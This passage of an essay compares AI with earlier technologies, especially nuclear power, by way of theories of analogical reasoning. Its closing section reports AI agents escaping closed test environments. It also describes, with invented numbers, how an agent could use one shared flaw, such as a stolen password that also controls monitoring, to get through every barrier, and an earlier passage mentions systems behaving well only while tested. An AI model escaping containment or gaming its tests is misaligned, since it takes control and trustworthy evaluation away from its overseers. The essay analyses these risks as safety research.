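In 1987 the computer scientists Todd Davies and Stuart Russell proposed a stricter standard, which would have excluded Schaumann's argument. They proposed that analogies should rely on a rule stating which properties determine the outcome. Suppose that the value of a used car depends only on its year, make, mileage, condition, colour and accident history. Anyone who knows the value of one car can then deduce the value of another that matches it on all six. Schaumann had no such rule for drugs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that medical researchers test drugs on animals without knowing every property that might matter, partly to guard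 against reactions that no theory predicts. Bartha's model allows for this, since it requires a clear connection and no known critical difference, but not a complete list of causes.

In the argument from Antarctic microbes to life on Mars, the shared cold counts against the conclusion. The microbes survive despite the cold because they have liquid water and the other things they need, so cold is a counteracting cause in both places.

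The microbes show that life can survive the cold of an Antarctic lake, but not that it could survive on Mars today, which is much colder on average. Ancient Mars was probably warmer than Antarctica, and this difference strengthens the inference because it reduces a counteracting cause, the cold.

Reid's argument compares Mars with the Earth as a whole. Most of the Earth is much warmer than Mars, so a critic could have objected that life depends on warmth and that the cold of Mars is a critical difference. Easwaran notes that the discovery of organisms in Antarctic ice and rocks, which is also the source of the other argument, answered this objection.

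Other discoveries affected Reid's argument more seriously. Life on Earth seems to need liquid water and an atmosphere, so the apparent lack of both on Mars greatly weakened the analogy. Evidence that Mars had both several billion years ago then revived it for the ancient planet. The lack of tides could still turn out to be a critical difference, since some scientists have suggested that life on Earth began in tide pools, and the moons of Mars are too small to have produced tides. The Antarctic microbes can't settle this, because they show only that life can continue in the cold once it exists. Whether life could have begun on Mars depends on a different connection in the source, the one between conditions on Earth and the origin of life.

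The two cases also suggest how to sort the differences between AI and an earlier technology. A difference weakens the inference if it removes something that safety depended on or adds a counteracting cause. It strengthens the inference if it removes or reduces a counteracting cause that was present in the source. A difference that affects neither what safety depended on nor the counteracting causes leaves the inference unchanged.

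### The justification from symmetry

Bartha argues that if an analogy passes his tests, its conclusion is worth investigating. He starts from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's principle that "problems which are essentially the same must receive essentially the same solution." People who argue by analogy rarely know that the source and target are essentially the same, so Bartha uses the weaker principle that if two problems *might* be essentially the same, they might have essentially the same solution. An argument that passes his tests shows that the source and target might be the same in the respects that matter, so the target might have the inferred feature.

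Easwaran explains the idea with a woman who is buying a used car and cares only about its make, year and colour. She knows that the first car is a 2006 Toyota but does not know its colour. She knows only that the second is a Toyota. If the first car is still worth considering, so is the second, because as far as she knows it could also be a 2006 model in the same colour. The reverse does not follow, because if she wants a 2009 model, she can rule out the first car but not the second.

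Bartha's full argument has two steps, which the case of morphine can illustrate. Imagine a pharmacologist who knows morphine's structure and its effect on mice's tails, but does not yet know that it relieves pain. She should not dismiss the possibility that it does, because she might soon discover that it is true. Bartha calls this step Reflection, since it requires people's present opinions to allow for what they might later come to believe. The other step is Symmetry. What she knows about morphine matches what Schaumann knew about meperidine in every critical respect, so he should also have taken seriously the possibility that meperidine relieves pain.

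The argument does not show that the possibility is likely, but Bartha claims that a good analogy does more than suggest ideas. He writes that such arguments "provide a measure of justification for their conclusion" (quoted by the philosopher Jody Azzouni). Whether they can also make the conclusion more probable is disputed. On the usual Bayesian account, evidence confirms a hypothesis by raising its probability, but the similarities in an analogy are often already known. In *Confirmation by analogy*, Nappo (2022) proposes a Bayesian framework in which analogies can still confirm a hypothesis, and finds that the framework agrees closely with Hesse's conditions.

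The main objection to Bartha's justification is that it would justify too many analogies, because a single shared critical factor is enough if nobody knows of a critical difference. This worried Easwaran for much of the book, but the argument from symmetry relieved most of his concern. Bartha acknowledges in his Stanford Encyclopedia entry that the model may be too vague or too permissive.

The problem is worst when people know little about the target, because a difference cannot count against an argument until someone has found it. Reid could propose life on Mars in 1785 partly because nobody knew how little air and liquid water the planet has. Likewise, people may not yet know the critical differences between a new technology and earlier ones, so arguments for incompatible conclusions about it may all meet Bartha's requirements.

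A defender can reply that passing only makes a conclusion worth investigating, and that investigation reveals the differences, as it did with Mars. This is a good reply for a pharmacologist, who can test a drug on animals before giving it to patients. It is less convincing when people want to act on a conclusion about safety before anyone has tested it. Besides whether the argument passes, they also need to know how strong it is and what remains unknown.

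Other critics object that the model leaves too much to judgement. Walliser, Zwirn and Zwirn (2021), in *Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme*, complain that Bartha lists criteria without showing how to combine them and leaves terms such as "critical" and "relevant" ambiguous. Easwaran thinks that relying on "good judgment" comes close to giving up on a model altogether, and Norton argues that no set of formal rules will be complete. Bartha replies that he meant to offer guidance in evaluating particular arguments, not a logic of analogy.

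That guidance is useful even when people disagree about which factors are critical. An advocate might say that a technology became safe because it was independently tested, while a critic says it became safe because its designs changed slowly. They will then disagree about whether AI's rapid development is a critical difference. Their disagreement is about why the earlier technology became safe, which historians and engineers can investigate.

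### A procedure for comparing technologies

Bartha developed his model mainly for mathematics and science, but it can be adapted to arguments about technology. The comparison between uranium and computing hardware can illustrate its steps. The same steps apply to warnings about AI, except that the outcome in question is harm instead of safety.

1. **State the conclusion.** It should specify the outcome, how long it is supposed to last, and whether the claim is that it can happen or that it will. "Controls on chips can keep a dangerous capability out of reach for good" and "controls on chips can delay its spread" are different conclusions, and a difference may be critical for one but not the other.

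2. **Say what produced that outcome in the source.** It isn't enough to say that few states have nuclear weapons, because that describes the outcome without explaining it. The scarcity of bomb material, which governments can monitor and restrict, is an explanation. If nobody can identify a cause or even a reliable correlation, there is no prior association to extend to AI.

3. **List what this cause depended on.** For each item, ask whether the outcome would still have occurred without it. Control of uranium depended on the material being necessary and difficult to produce. For the control to last, the amount needed for a bomb also had to stay roughly the same. Radiation helps inspectors to find the material, but they have other methods too, so it is a secondary feature.

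4. **Look for each item in AI.** Mark it as present, absent or unknown, and check whether something else could do the same job. For inspectors, the power consumption of a data centre can partly replace radiation as a sign. If AI lacks a critical factor and has no substitute, there is a critical difference. AI has no counterpart to the fixed critical mass, so the argument for permanent control fails. An advocate can then go back to the first step and defend the more modest conclusion that controls can delay the spread of a capability.

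5. **Look for counteracting causes.** Include any that the source also had, because a cause that did little harm there may be stronger in AI. The ease of copying a model's weights works against even a delay. It is also worth looking for obstacles that were greater in the source, such as the larger number of suppliers of nuclear-related equipment.

6. **List the unknowns.** In the case of chips, these include how quickly algorithms will improve, whether larger training runs will keep producing better models, and how well developers can protect their weights. Unknowns do not defeat an argument, but they limit how much anyone can rely on it. Listing them also makes it harder to mistake ignorance of a difference for evidence that there isn't one.

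7. **Give a verdict.** If there is a critical difference, the analogy does not support the conclusion as stated. If there is none and at least one critical factor is present, the conclusion is prima facie plausible, and the five determinants help to show how strong the argument is. For chips, the claim of permanent control fails at the fourth step, while the claim of a delay is prima facie plausible as long as the weights stay secure.

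## Does a known mechanism count for more than a record of survival?

Bartha's model requires an explanation of what made an earlier technology safe. Some people would skip that step and argue that humanity will probably survive AI because it has survived gunpowder, dynamite, nuclear weapons and much else. Their argument relies only on how many times things turned out well.

Arguing from a record of survival is enumerative induction, which means inferring the next case from the number of past cases, without saying why they turned out as they did. Mechanism-based induction means inferring the next case from a known cause of the past outcomes, after checking that the cause is still present. Someone whose house has stayed dry for thirty years can reason either way, by counting the dry years or by pointing to the levee that holds back the river. While the levee stands, both methods support the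 conclusion that the house will stay dry next year. If someone removes it, she can still count thirty dry years, but they are no longer a good guide.

### What are ten survivals worth?

Under Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, if something has succeeded *s* times in *n* trials, the probability that it succeeds next time is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Suppose, for illustration, that humanity has developed ten technologies that could have caused a catastrophe and has survived all ten. The rule then gives a probability of 11/12, or about 0.92, that it will survive the next such technology.

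Laplace's rule assumes that every technology has the same unknown chance *p* of turning out safely, and that all values of *p* between 0 and 1 are equally likely before any evidence. The probability of ten survivals in a row is *p*¹⁰, so ten survivals make high values of *p* more credible than low ones. The probability of surviving the next technology is the average of *p* weighted by *p*¹⁰, which is the integral of *p*¹¹ from 0 to 1 divided by the integral of *p*¹⁰, or (1/12)/(1/11) = 11/12. Even under these assumptions, the record is not very reassuring for a civilisation that keeps inventing dangerous things, because the same method gives a probability of only 11/21, about 0.52, that humanity will survive all of the next ten.

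The result depends on which technologies people count, since adding ninety that were never very dangerous would raise it to 101/102. The tally also could never include a technology that had killed everyone, because only survivors can compile it.

The number of cases cannot be all that matters. In *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy*, Davies and Russell imagine someone who has examined a single red robin, whose legs are longer than its beak and whose beak is scratched. She can reasonably expect the next robin to have legs longer than its beak, but not to have a scratch, even though she has seen one example of each and no counterexample to either. This is because a robin inherits its proportions but gets a scratch by accident.

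A technology may have a good safety record because something reliably prevented a disaster, or because a disaster was quite possible and happened not to occur. Either case adds one to the count of technologies we have survived. Historians still dispute which explains the absence of nuclear war.

### The same record with a cause added

Now suppose that someone has found a cause that protected people in all ten cases. It might be that faults led to small accidents first, which gave engineers time to correct them before a large one. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that this cause is also present in AI. If it is, the probability that AI turns out safely is 0.95, and if it isn't, the probability is 0.6. These numbers are invented too. The overall probability is

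0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.285 + 0.42 = 0.705.

The probability of a catastrophe is therefore 0.295, about three and a half times what Laplace's rule gave. The next table shows what happens when only the first number changes.

| Chance that the protecting cause is present in AI | Chance that AI turns out safely |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.635 |
| 0.3 | 0.705 |
| 0.5 | 0.775 |
| 0.9 | 0.915 |
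| 1 | 0.95 |

Humanity's record is the same in every row. To reach Laplace's 0.92, one would have to be slightly more than 90% sure that the cause is present in AI, and only evidence about AI could justify that. The calculation isn't biased towards pessimism, because anyone certain that the cause is present could put the probability above 0.92.

The ten survivals are still evidence of how reliably the cause works, if it was present each time, so they help in estimating the 0.95. Replacing that figure with Laplace's 11/12 would only lower the result from 0.705 to 0.695. But the survivals are not evidence that AI has the cause. We also can't learn from them what happens without it, because none of the ten technologies lacked it. The 0.6 is therefore little more than a guess, and lowering it to 0.4 would reduce the result to 0.565.

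A defender of the tally could reply that the ten technologies became safe for different reasons, so it is a mistake to rely on a single cause. Perhaps all ten became safe because, more generally, people notice dangers and respond to them. Makrehchi's view that societies eventually learned to govern several historical upheavals fits this reply. The point is fair, and anyone who accepts it has a reason to raise the first number. But the defender is now proposing a mechanism. To notice a danger and respond, people need time, some warning, and mistakes small enough to survive. The tally can't show whether people will have these with AI, because that depends on what AI is like.

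### Norton on facts and forms

John Norton holds that a tally of past cases, like an analogy, supports a conclusion about a new case only if some fact is true of both the old cases and the new one. When Galileo inferred that the moon has mountains, he relied on the fact that sunlight casts shadows there as it does on Earth. On Norton's view, then, applying a tally of past technologies to AI requires evidence about AI itself.

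*The Material Theory of Induction* explains how Galileo used that fact to calculate the height of the moon's mountains. When a bright point first appears in the dark part of the moon, the ray that reaches it has just grazed the surface at the edge of the sunlit part. The point must therefore stand above the surface, and the farther it is from the edge, the higher it must be. Some of Galileo's points appeared more than a twentieth of the moon's diameter from the edge, and he calculated that the highest mountains rose about four miles. *The Material Theory of Induction* adds that a person turning their head in a lantern-lit room would have been as good a comparison as the Earth, since the light reaches the tip of the nose before the rest of it.

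Galileo's risk was in accepting the fact, since the rest of his argument was geometry. He suspected that a substance denser than its surroundings covered the moon and affected the light. If it had bent the sunlight enough, his mountain tops could have been something like mirages. Norton thinks the way to reduce such a risk is to find out more about light on the moon.

Engineers treat some of their analogies in the same way. Hot gas flowing through a pipe loses both momentum and heat to the wall. In the nineteenth century Osborne Reynolds proposed that the same process carries both. The modern form of his analogy is the equation *f*/8 = *St*, where the friction factor *f* measures the loss of momentum and the Stanton number *St* measures the rate of heat transfer. Friction is much easier to measure, so engineers would like to calculate heat transfer from it. They found by measurement that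 the equation fails for smooth flow and for turbulent liquids, and holds only roughly for turbulent gases.

Someone applying Norton's advice to AI would first state the fact that AI and electricity supposedly share, for example that faults lead to small accidents before large ones, and then investigate whether it is true of AI. If it is, they no longer need the comparison with electricity, and if it isn't, the comparison can't help them.

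### Bartha's reply

Bartha accepts Norton's account of Galileo, but he thinks Norton's theory works only when people can identify the common fact, have independent support for it, and are not trying to establish that fact itself. He argues that in many good analogies, the common fact is the conclusion of the reasoning.

In the argument from rectangles to boxes, for example, a general theorem covers both shapes, and anyone who knew it could deduce the result about boxes immediately. But the analogy is useful to a mathematician who hasn't found the theorem yet, and it may help her find it.

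Bartha's other main example is from nineteenth-century physics. Hydrogen gives off light only at certain frequencies, just as a tuning fork or a vibrating string produces sound only at certain frequencies. George Stokes and George Stoney suggested that the two might have a similar explanation, so physicists looked for whole-number ratios between the frequencies of the light. They had no independent evidence that atoms vibrate like tuning forks, since that was the hypothesis they were testing. Norton's theory implies that their inference was unwarranted, although many physicists at the time considered it plausible. Bartha also objects that Norton tells people to look for the common fact without helping them find it, whereas his own model gives them a starting point.

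Bartha is right that an analogy can start an inquiry. Without the example of earlier technologies, people might never ask whether small accidents come before large ones in AI. Yet his physics example also shows how little such an argument can establish. The whole-number ratios proved wrong, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, quantum theory later gave an entirely different explanation of the light. The physicists lost only time and effort, but people who act on an untested conclusion about safety risk much more.

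So it makes sense to use Bartha's model to decide which protecting causes to look for, and to require Norton's independent support before relying on one. In the numerical example, an analogy that passes Bartha's tests makes it worth asking whether AI has the protecting cause, but it does not show whether the chance is 0.3 or 0.9.

### Could a rule settle the matter?

Davies and Russell asked what background knowledge would make an argument by analogy certain. They describe two cars, John's and Bob's, both 1982 Mustangs of the same model with the same engine. If John's car is worth $3,500, Bob's is probably worth about the same, but we can't infer anything about the colour of Bob's car from the fact that John's is red.

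They set two conditions for the knowledge that justifies the first inference. Together with the facts about both cars, it must guarantee the conclusion. It must also be insufficient without John's price, since otherwise there would be no reason to mention his car. A price list that included this model would meet the first condition but fail the second.

A determination rule, such as the earlier one about the value of used cars, meets both. It has the form *Q* = *F*(*P*₁, ..., *P*ₘ), where *Q* is the outcome, here the price, and *P*₁ to *P*ₘ are the properties that determine it. We don't need to know *F*, because we can take the price from John's car.

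Davies and Russell also show how such a rule picks out the right source. Their computer program has to work out what language Jack speaks. Jack is British, male and six feet tall. Giuseppe, who speaks Italian, is also male and six feet tall. Jill, who speaks English, is British, female and two inches shorter. Given the rule that nationality determines native language (the Swiss are an exception), the program bases its answer on Jill, even though Giuseppe resembles Jack in more ways. If people had a rule like this for the safety of technologies, they might find that the best precedent for AI is one that hardly anyone mentions.

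In such a rule, *Q* would be whether a technology avoids catastrophe. The properties might include how fast it changes, how much damage one failure can do, whether failures give warning, how many people control it, and how competent its regulators are. Nobody knows the complete list, and there are too few cases to work it out. Ten yes-or-no properties can combine in 1,024 ways, and from ten technologies we could learn the outcome for at most ten of those combinations.

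Luck makes the problem worse, because if two technologies could match on every property and still turn out differently, those properties don't determine the outcome. *Determination, uniformity, and relevance* (1988) proposes a statistical counterpart to determination, called uniformity, which might suit such cases better. But estimating it would take many examples, and there are few dangerous technologies to learn from.

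Even a perfect determination rule might not help with AI, because it allows an inference only when the source and target agree on every property it lists. If the speed of change is on the list, and AI changes faster than any earlier technology did, then no earlier technology matches. People would then need to know the function *F* itself, which would amount to a theory of what makes technologies safe. Davies and Russell left open how to acquire determination rules in general, though they suggested deducing them from other facts or inferring them from examples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that establishing such a rule is at least as hard as justifying the original analogy.

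### Comparing mechanisms where they are likely to differ

People who lack a complete rule can still compare parts of the mechanism. The philosopher Daniel Steel developed a way to do this in his book *Across the Boundaries*, which Trott reviews in detail in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*. Steel's main examples come from biology and social science, where researchers study one population to learn about another. For instance, they may test a chemical on rats to find out whether it causes cancer in people.

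The easiest method is to assume that a result carries over unless there is reason to think it doesn't. Steel calls this simple induction and objects that it is easiest to justify when people know least. Bartha's model has the same weakness.

Researchers could instead check that the same mechanism operates in people. But this can lead them into what Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. They use rats because they can learn only so much from people directly. If they must first understand the whole mechanism in people, they no longer need the rats. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, gives a simple case in which *X* causes *Z*, and *Z* causes *Y*, in the source. Anyone who confirms both links in the target has already shown that *X* causes *Y* there.

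Steel's solution is comparative process tracing. Researchers first trace the mechanism in the source, then compare it with the target's mechanism only at the stages where a difference is likely and would change the outcome. The most useful stages to compare are late ones that any effect has to pass through, because an earlier difference that matters should show up there too.

His main example is aflatoxins, which are poisons produced by mould. They cause liver cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. People exposed to them had more liver cancer than others, but many of those people also had hepatitis B, which causes liver cancer too. Researchers could not ethically test aflatoxins on people, so they compared how rats, mice and people process them. The first phase is similar in all three, and even faster in mice. In the second phase, mice break down the harmful product very effectively,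 while rats and people do not. In rats the product also binds to DNA and leads to a particular kind of mutation, which researchers also found in human cells in the laboratory. They could therefore conclude that rats were the better model for people without following the whole process in a living person.

A comparison that stopped at the first phase would have missed the difference that protects mice. People comparing AI with an earlier technology can likewise match the early stages and overlook a late one. Suppose a technology becomes safe in four stages: a fault appears, someone notices it, someone with authority orders a repair or a shutdown, and the order works. Testing, licensing and incident reporting all depend on the last stage. If developers could not reliably repair or shut down an AI system, better testing would reveal more faults without making the system much safer.

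Developers can study this stage in current AI systems by checking how well their repairs fix minor faults. They don't have to know how AI will turn out, so they at least partly avoid the circular reasoning.

Khosrowi explains why they may not avoid it completely. He distinguishes attributive extrapolation, which concerns whether one observed event caused another, from predictive extrapolation, which concerns something that has not happened yet. The aflatoxin case was attributive, because people had already eaten the poison and developed cancer. When researchers want to predict the effect of a new policy, neither the policy nor its effect exists yet in the target, so they cannot observe the late stages, which would be the most informative. Khosrowi argues that economists then cannot establish from the quantitative data they prefer whether two populations are similar enough, and suggests that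 they may need qualitative evidence as well.

Most arguments about AI safety involve predictions about systems more capable than today's and protections that no one has yet tried on them. Successful repairs to current systems support such predictions only if repairs keep working the same way on later systems. Assuming that they will is also an extrapolation, though usually a shorter one than from electricity to AI.

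Khosrowi also points out that the same cause can have different effects in different places. Smaller classes may help pupils more when their teachers are good, so a district with weaker teachers would gain less from them. Extra lessons may help pupils in one place but harm them in another, where classmates look down on anyone who needs help. In a third place, the cause may have no effect. Independent testing might also work less well for AI. There might be too few qualified testers, each test might catch a smaller share of the faults, or a system might behave well only while being tested. In the numerical example, the 0.95 applies only if the protecting cause is as effective in AI as it was in the earlier technologies.

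A new technology can also change the conditions that made the old mechanism work, so someone who understood that mechanism could still be wrong about what happens next. Steel takes an example from the anthropologist James Scott, who studied a Malaysian village where a government irrigation project let farmers grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first almost everyone was better off. But the second crop left less time for the harvest, and landowners found it better to rent machines than to hire workers. Poorer villagers lost wages, as well as the feasts and harvest bonuses that wealthy farmers had used to make sure they had workers when they needed them.

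AI could change the institutions that would have to control it. For example, if regulators came to rely on an AI company's own systems to test its products, the testing would no longer be independent, even if it was when someone first compared AI with electricity. Anyone who finds that the mechanism that protected people from an earlier technology also applies to AI today would need to check again as AI spreads.

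## Does the safety record of nuclear power carry over to AI?

According to the nuclear power argument, engineering and licensing made reactors acceptably safe and can do the same for AI. Nuclear power is a good source for an analogy because engineers know a lot about why reactors fail and why they usually don't.

The procedure adapted from Bartha begins with the conclusion, which is ambiguous here. It could mean that engineering and licensing can reduce the harm AI systems do, or that they can keep even the most capable systems under human control, reliably enough that society should let companies build them. The first, more modest claim is enough for someone campaigning for outside audits, but anyone who takes comfort from reactors when thinking about advanced AI needs the second.

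### How many people has nuclear power killed?

Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* compares energy sources by deaths from accidents and air pollution per terawatt-hour of electricity. A terawatt-hour is roughly what 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year.

| Energy source | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Coal | 25 |
| Oil | 18 |
| Gas | 3 |
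| Hydropower | 1.3 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

The nuclear figure is 2,747 deaths (433 from Chernobyl and 2,314 from Fukushima) divided by the 96,876 terawatt-hours that reactors generated between 1965 and 2021. Such tolls depend heavily on method. An older edition of Our World in Data attributed 4,000 deaths to Chernobyl, which would raise the rate to about 0.07 deaths per terawatt-hour. But nuclear power would have had to kill about 290,000 people to be as deadly as gas, so it stays near the bottom of the table with either estimate.

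Most of these people did not die of radiation. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* attributes more than 2,200 deaths at Fukushima to the evacuation, through stress, exhaustion, hospital closures and suicide. The Japanese government has acknowledged one death from radiation. At Chernobyl, the explosion killed two workers, and 28 more people died of radiation sickness. By 2015, the accident had also caused about 5,000 thyroid cancers among people who were under 18 when it happened.

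A low death rate is weak evidence that a technology is safe when its worst accident may not have happened yet. Hydropower's rate of 1.3 deaths per terawatt-hour comes almost entirely from the 1975 failure of the Banqiao Dam in China, which killed about 171,000 people. Without that one event, the rate would be 0.04, and hydropower would look as safe as wind power.

### How often do reactors melt down?

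Deaths are also a poor guide to how often engineers lose control of a reactor. In 1979 part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, yet the two million people nearby received an average radiation dose of about a sixth of that from a chest X-ray. Safety analysts therefore count cases of core damage, in which the fuel overheats so badly that dangerous amounts of radioactive material could escape from it.

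Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, found eight commercial reactors, three of them at Fukushima, in which a significant amount of fuel had melted. By the end of 2012 the world's reactors had run for a total of 15,247 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year), so the observed rate was about one case in 1,900 reactor-years. The industry had promised a far lower rate for the new reactors it planned in India. The French company Areva estimated one in 1.4 million reactor-years for its design, and India's nuclear operator gave one in ten million for the Russian-designed reactors at Kudankulam. A rate of one in ten million would produce an expected 0.0015 cases in 15,247 reactor-years. Raju calculated, on assumptions that favoured the industry, that the probability that the true rate was that low was about 4 × 10⁻²⁴.

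Those estimates were for newer designs than the ones that had accidents. Raju accounted for this by assuming that safety improved exponentially over time, but still could not reconcile the estimates with the accident record.

Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, object to calculating such rates by dividing the world's accidents by its reactor-years. This treats all reactors as interchangeable, although their designs, sites and regulators differ and operators have changed many plants after accidents. Risk assessments for American reactors put the average at about one case of core damage per 20,000 reactor-years. American reactors of the usual water-cooled type have had one such accident, Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years. At the estimated average rate, we would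 expect 3,840/20,000, or 0.19, accidents in that time, and the chance of at least one would be 1 − *e*^(−0.19), about 17%. The American record is therefore compatible with the American estimates, but a record of eight accidents is not compatible with an estimate of one in ten million.

So the first premise of the nuclear power argument is true in a limited sense. Nuclear power kills few people relative to the electricity it supplies, but engineers have lost control of reactors far more often than some of their calculations implied. Society could tolerate eight damaged cores because each did limited harm. The same failure rate would be much harder to accept in a technology where a single failure might be irreversible.

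The objection to pooling accident data from different reactors also applies to AI. If the record of a boiling-water reactor in Japan is a doubtful guide to the safety of one in Ohio, we can't use the accident rate of reactors to estimate a rate for AI. The argument from nuclear power to AI therefore depends on what caused nuclear power's safety record.

### What made reactors safe?

Engineers can use physics to predict much of what a reactor will do before they build it. A chain reaction is steady when each fission leads, on average, to exactly one more. Suppose the average rises to 1.001. If every neutron appeared immediately and caused the next fission within a ten-thousandth of a second, the power would grow about 20,000-fold in one second, and no operator could respond. But about 0.65% of the neutrons from uranium-235 appear later, mostly after several seconds. At an average of 1.001,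 the reaction can't grow without these delayed neutrons, so its power takes about a minute to grow by a factor of 2.7, which is slow enough for control rods to keep up easily.

In most reactors, heat also slows the reaction. Hot uranium fuel captures more neutrons without splitting. As the cooling water warms, it becomes less dense and slows fewer neutrons to the speeds at which they readily split uranium. This protection works even if no sensor or operator detects a problem. Chernobyl's reactor was a dangerous exception, because at low power, steam in its cooling channels sped up the reaction.

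As a backup to the physics, reactors have several barriers, usually metal tubes around the fuel, a steel vessel around the core and a containment building around the vessel. The containment building at Three Mile Island held almost all the radioactive material even though about half the core had melted. Chernobyl had no comparable building.

Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to analyse how such protections could fail. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) describes its two main tools, which a US study of reactor safety first applied on a large scale in 1975. A fault tree starts from a disaster, such as a melted core, and works backwards to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. An event tree starts from a first mishap, such as a burst pipe, and follows it forwards as each protection works or fails. Analysts estimate how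 often each part fails and multiply the chances along a path. In 1966 General Electric argued that three major subsystems would each fail once in a hundred years, so the chance that all three would fail in the same year was (1/100)³, or one in a million.

That multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. Raju illustrates the danger with Fukushima, where the 2011 tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 backup diesel generators at once. If each generator had a one-in-ten chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that exactly 12 would fail in the same year would be 13 × 0.1¹² × 0.9, or about one in 85 billion.

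Risk assessment has been useful despite such errors, partly because it relies on events that are common enough to count. Core melts are rare, but pumps and valves fail fairly often, and one pump is much like another. Siu and colleagues report that the failure rates analysts assumed for components have generally agreed with experience. The method is also more dependable for comparing two versions of the same plant than for predicting an absolute rate, because many of the errors affect both versions equally. Analysts can also add paths they had missed. They developed detailed fire models after the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, and started to examine reactors during shutdown after a French study found the danger during shutdown comparable to that at full power.

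US regulators require a numerical estimate of core-damage frequency before they license a reactor, as Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021) note, although they criticise the assumptions behind the estimate. Accidents have also led to changes in equipment, procedures and rules. Visualizing Energy reports that the frequency of core damage in the United States fell by a factor of five between 1992 and 2005. But by one assessment, Fukushima raised near-term risk by as much as the previous thirty years of improvements had reduced it.

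Nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributed. The two most likely to have been critical are that engineers could predict how a reactor fails and that the barriers did not usually fail together. If either had been missing, it is hard to see how the other causes could have worked. A regulator, for example, would have had little to check an application against. Precise risk estimates were evidently not critical, since reactors became fairly safe without them.

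### What does AI have in late 2026?

The table compares the two technologies on each cause.

| Cause of reactor safety | Nearest counterpart in AI | Status in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Physics that predicts failure | Tests of what a model does | No comparable theory |
| Feedback that slows the reaction | Automatic pauses in training | Partial substitute |
| Several barriers | Isolation, monitoring and training for safe behaviour | Present, but may fail together |
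| Component failure rates | Expert estimates in broad ranges | Partial substitute |
| A licence before operation | Safety cases that companies review themselves | Mostly absent |
| Changes after accidents | Pauses and incident reports | Partly present |

The largest gap between nuclear power and AI is in predicting failures. Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, write that nuclear engineers can specify and bound the ways a plant fails, but that this isn't true of general-purpose AI in open-ended settings. The EU's code of practice for AI calls for "state of the art" risk assessment, but experts don't yet agree on what qualifies.

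In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) try to keep as much of the nuclear method as they can. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines and transformers and combine their failure rates, but a neural network has no such parts. In their method, assessors instead work through a model's capabilities, knowledge, tools and access, and the areas of society it could affect. They trace paths forwards from a capability to a harm and backwards from a harm to the capabilities it would need. They then place the likelihood and severity of each harm in broad bands, such as factors of ten, and write down their assumptions. This can reveal dangers that a shorter list would miss, as fault trees did for reactors. But it can't make up for the lack of failure data comparable to the nuclear industry's thousands of records of failed pumps, so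 assessors choose the bands largely by judgement.

Developers have also borrowed the safety case. An early paper, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), proposes that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as an argument about a system "in a given context". That context is easier to define for a reactor, which stays on one site and does one job, than for a model that millions of people may use for different purposes.

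In September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases covering the training of its most advanced models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an "aspirational north star" but says it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The Chinese journalist 卜 describes the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. One employee writes a report looking for flaws in the safety case, the training team has to answer it, and each of the senior leaders who review the case can veto the training run. Auditors must have enough access to check the argument. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alarm in time, training stops automatically.

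The automatic stop on training resembles the emergency shutdown of a reactor, in which control rods drop into the core when instruments detect trouble. It has no equivalent of the feedback that slows an overheating reactor even when every instrument fails, so training continues if the monitor misses what a model is doing.

The veto, too, differs from a licence, because the people who hold it work for the company that wants to train the model. In the same month Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, called for mandatory national safety requirements in the United States in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). OpenAI has since proposed that companies prove their safeguards adequate each time a model is about to pass a set level of capability, according to a Greek news report, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). This would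 resemble a licensing test, but the proposal leaves open who would enforce it. It also relies partly on a measure of how well a model predicts text, and outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published for that measure. The blogger thezvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a joint standards body for early 2027.

### A system that can look for gaps in its barriers

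Engineers and governments might fill many of these gaps, since the early nuclear industry also lacked mature methods. A difference in how the two technologies behave may be harder to remove. Unlike a reactor, an AI agent (a model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps) constantly chooses what to do next based on the results of its actions. When one approach fails, it tries another, and it may treat a safety barrier as another obstacle to completing the task. It could do this without being conscious or wanting freedom.

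More than once in 2026, OpenAI's agents left the closed environments meant to contain them and reached outside systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that the company should not rely on isolation alone.

Goal-directed behaviour matters to the analogy because it undermines both of the likely critical factors. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that a fixed failure rate does not describe a system that can discover and exploit new ways to fail. They compare assessing such a system to modelling a control system whose logic might rewrite itself while running.

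The effect on barriers is easy to show with invented numbers. Suppose that three barriers around an agent each fail once in a hundred attempts. If they fail independently, an attempt gets through all three once in a million times. Now suppose that once in a thousand attempts the agent finds a flaw that opens all three, such as a stolen password that also gives control of the monitoring system. The chance of getting through is then

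0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.001.

The flaw shared by the barriers has made escape a thousand times more likely, and improving any one barrier would hardly help. The tsunami at Fukushima similarly disabled backup generators through a weakness they shared, but an AI, unlike a tsunami, could search for such a weakness.

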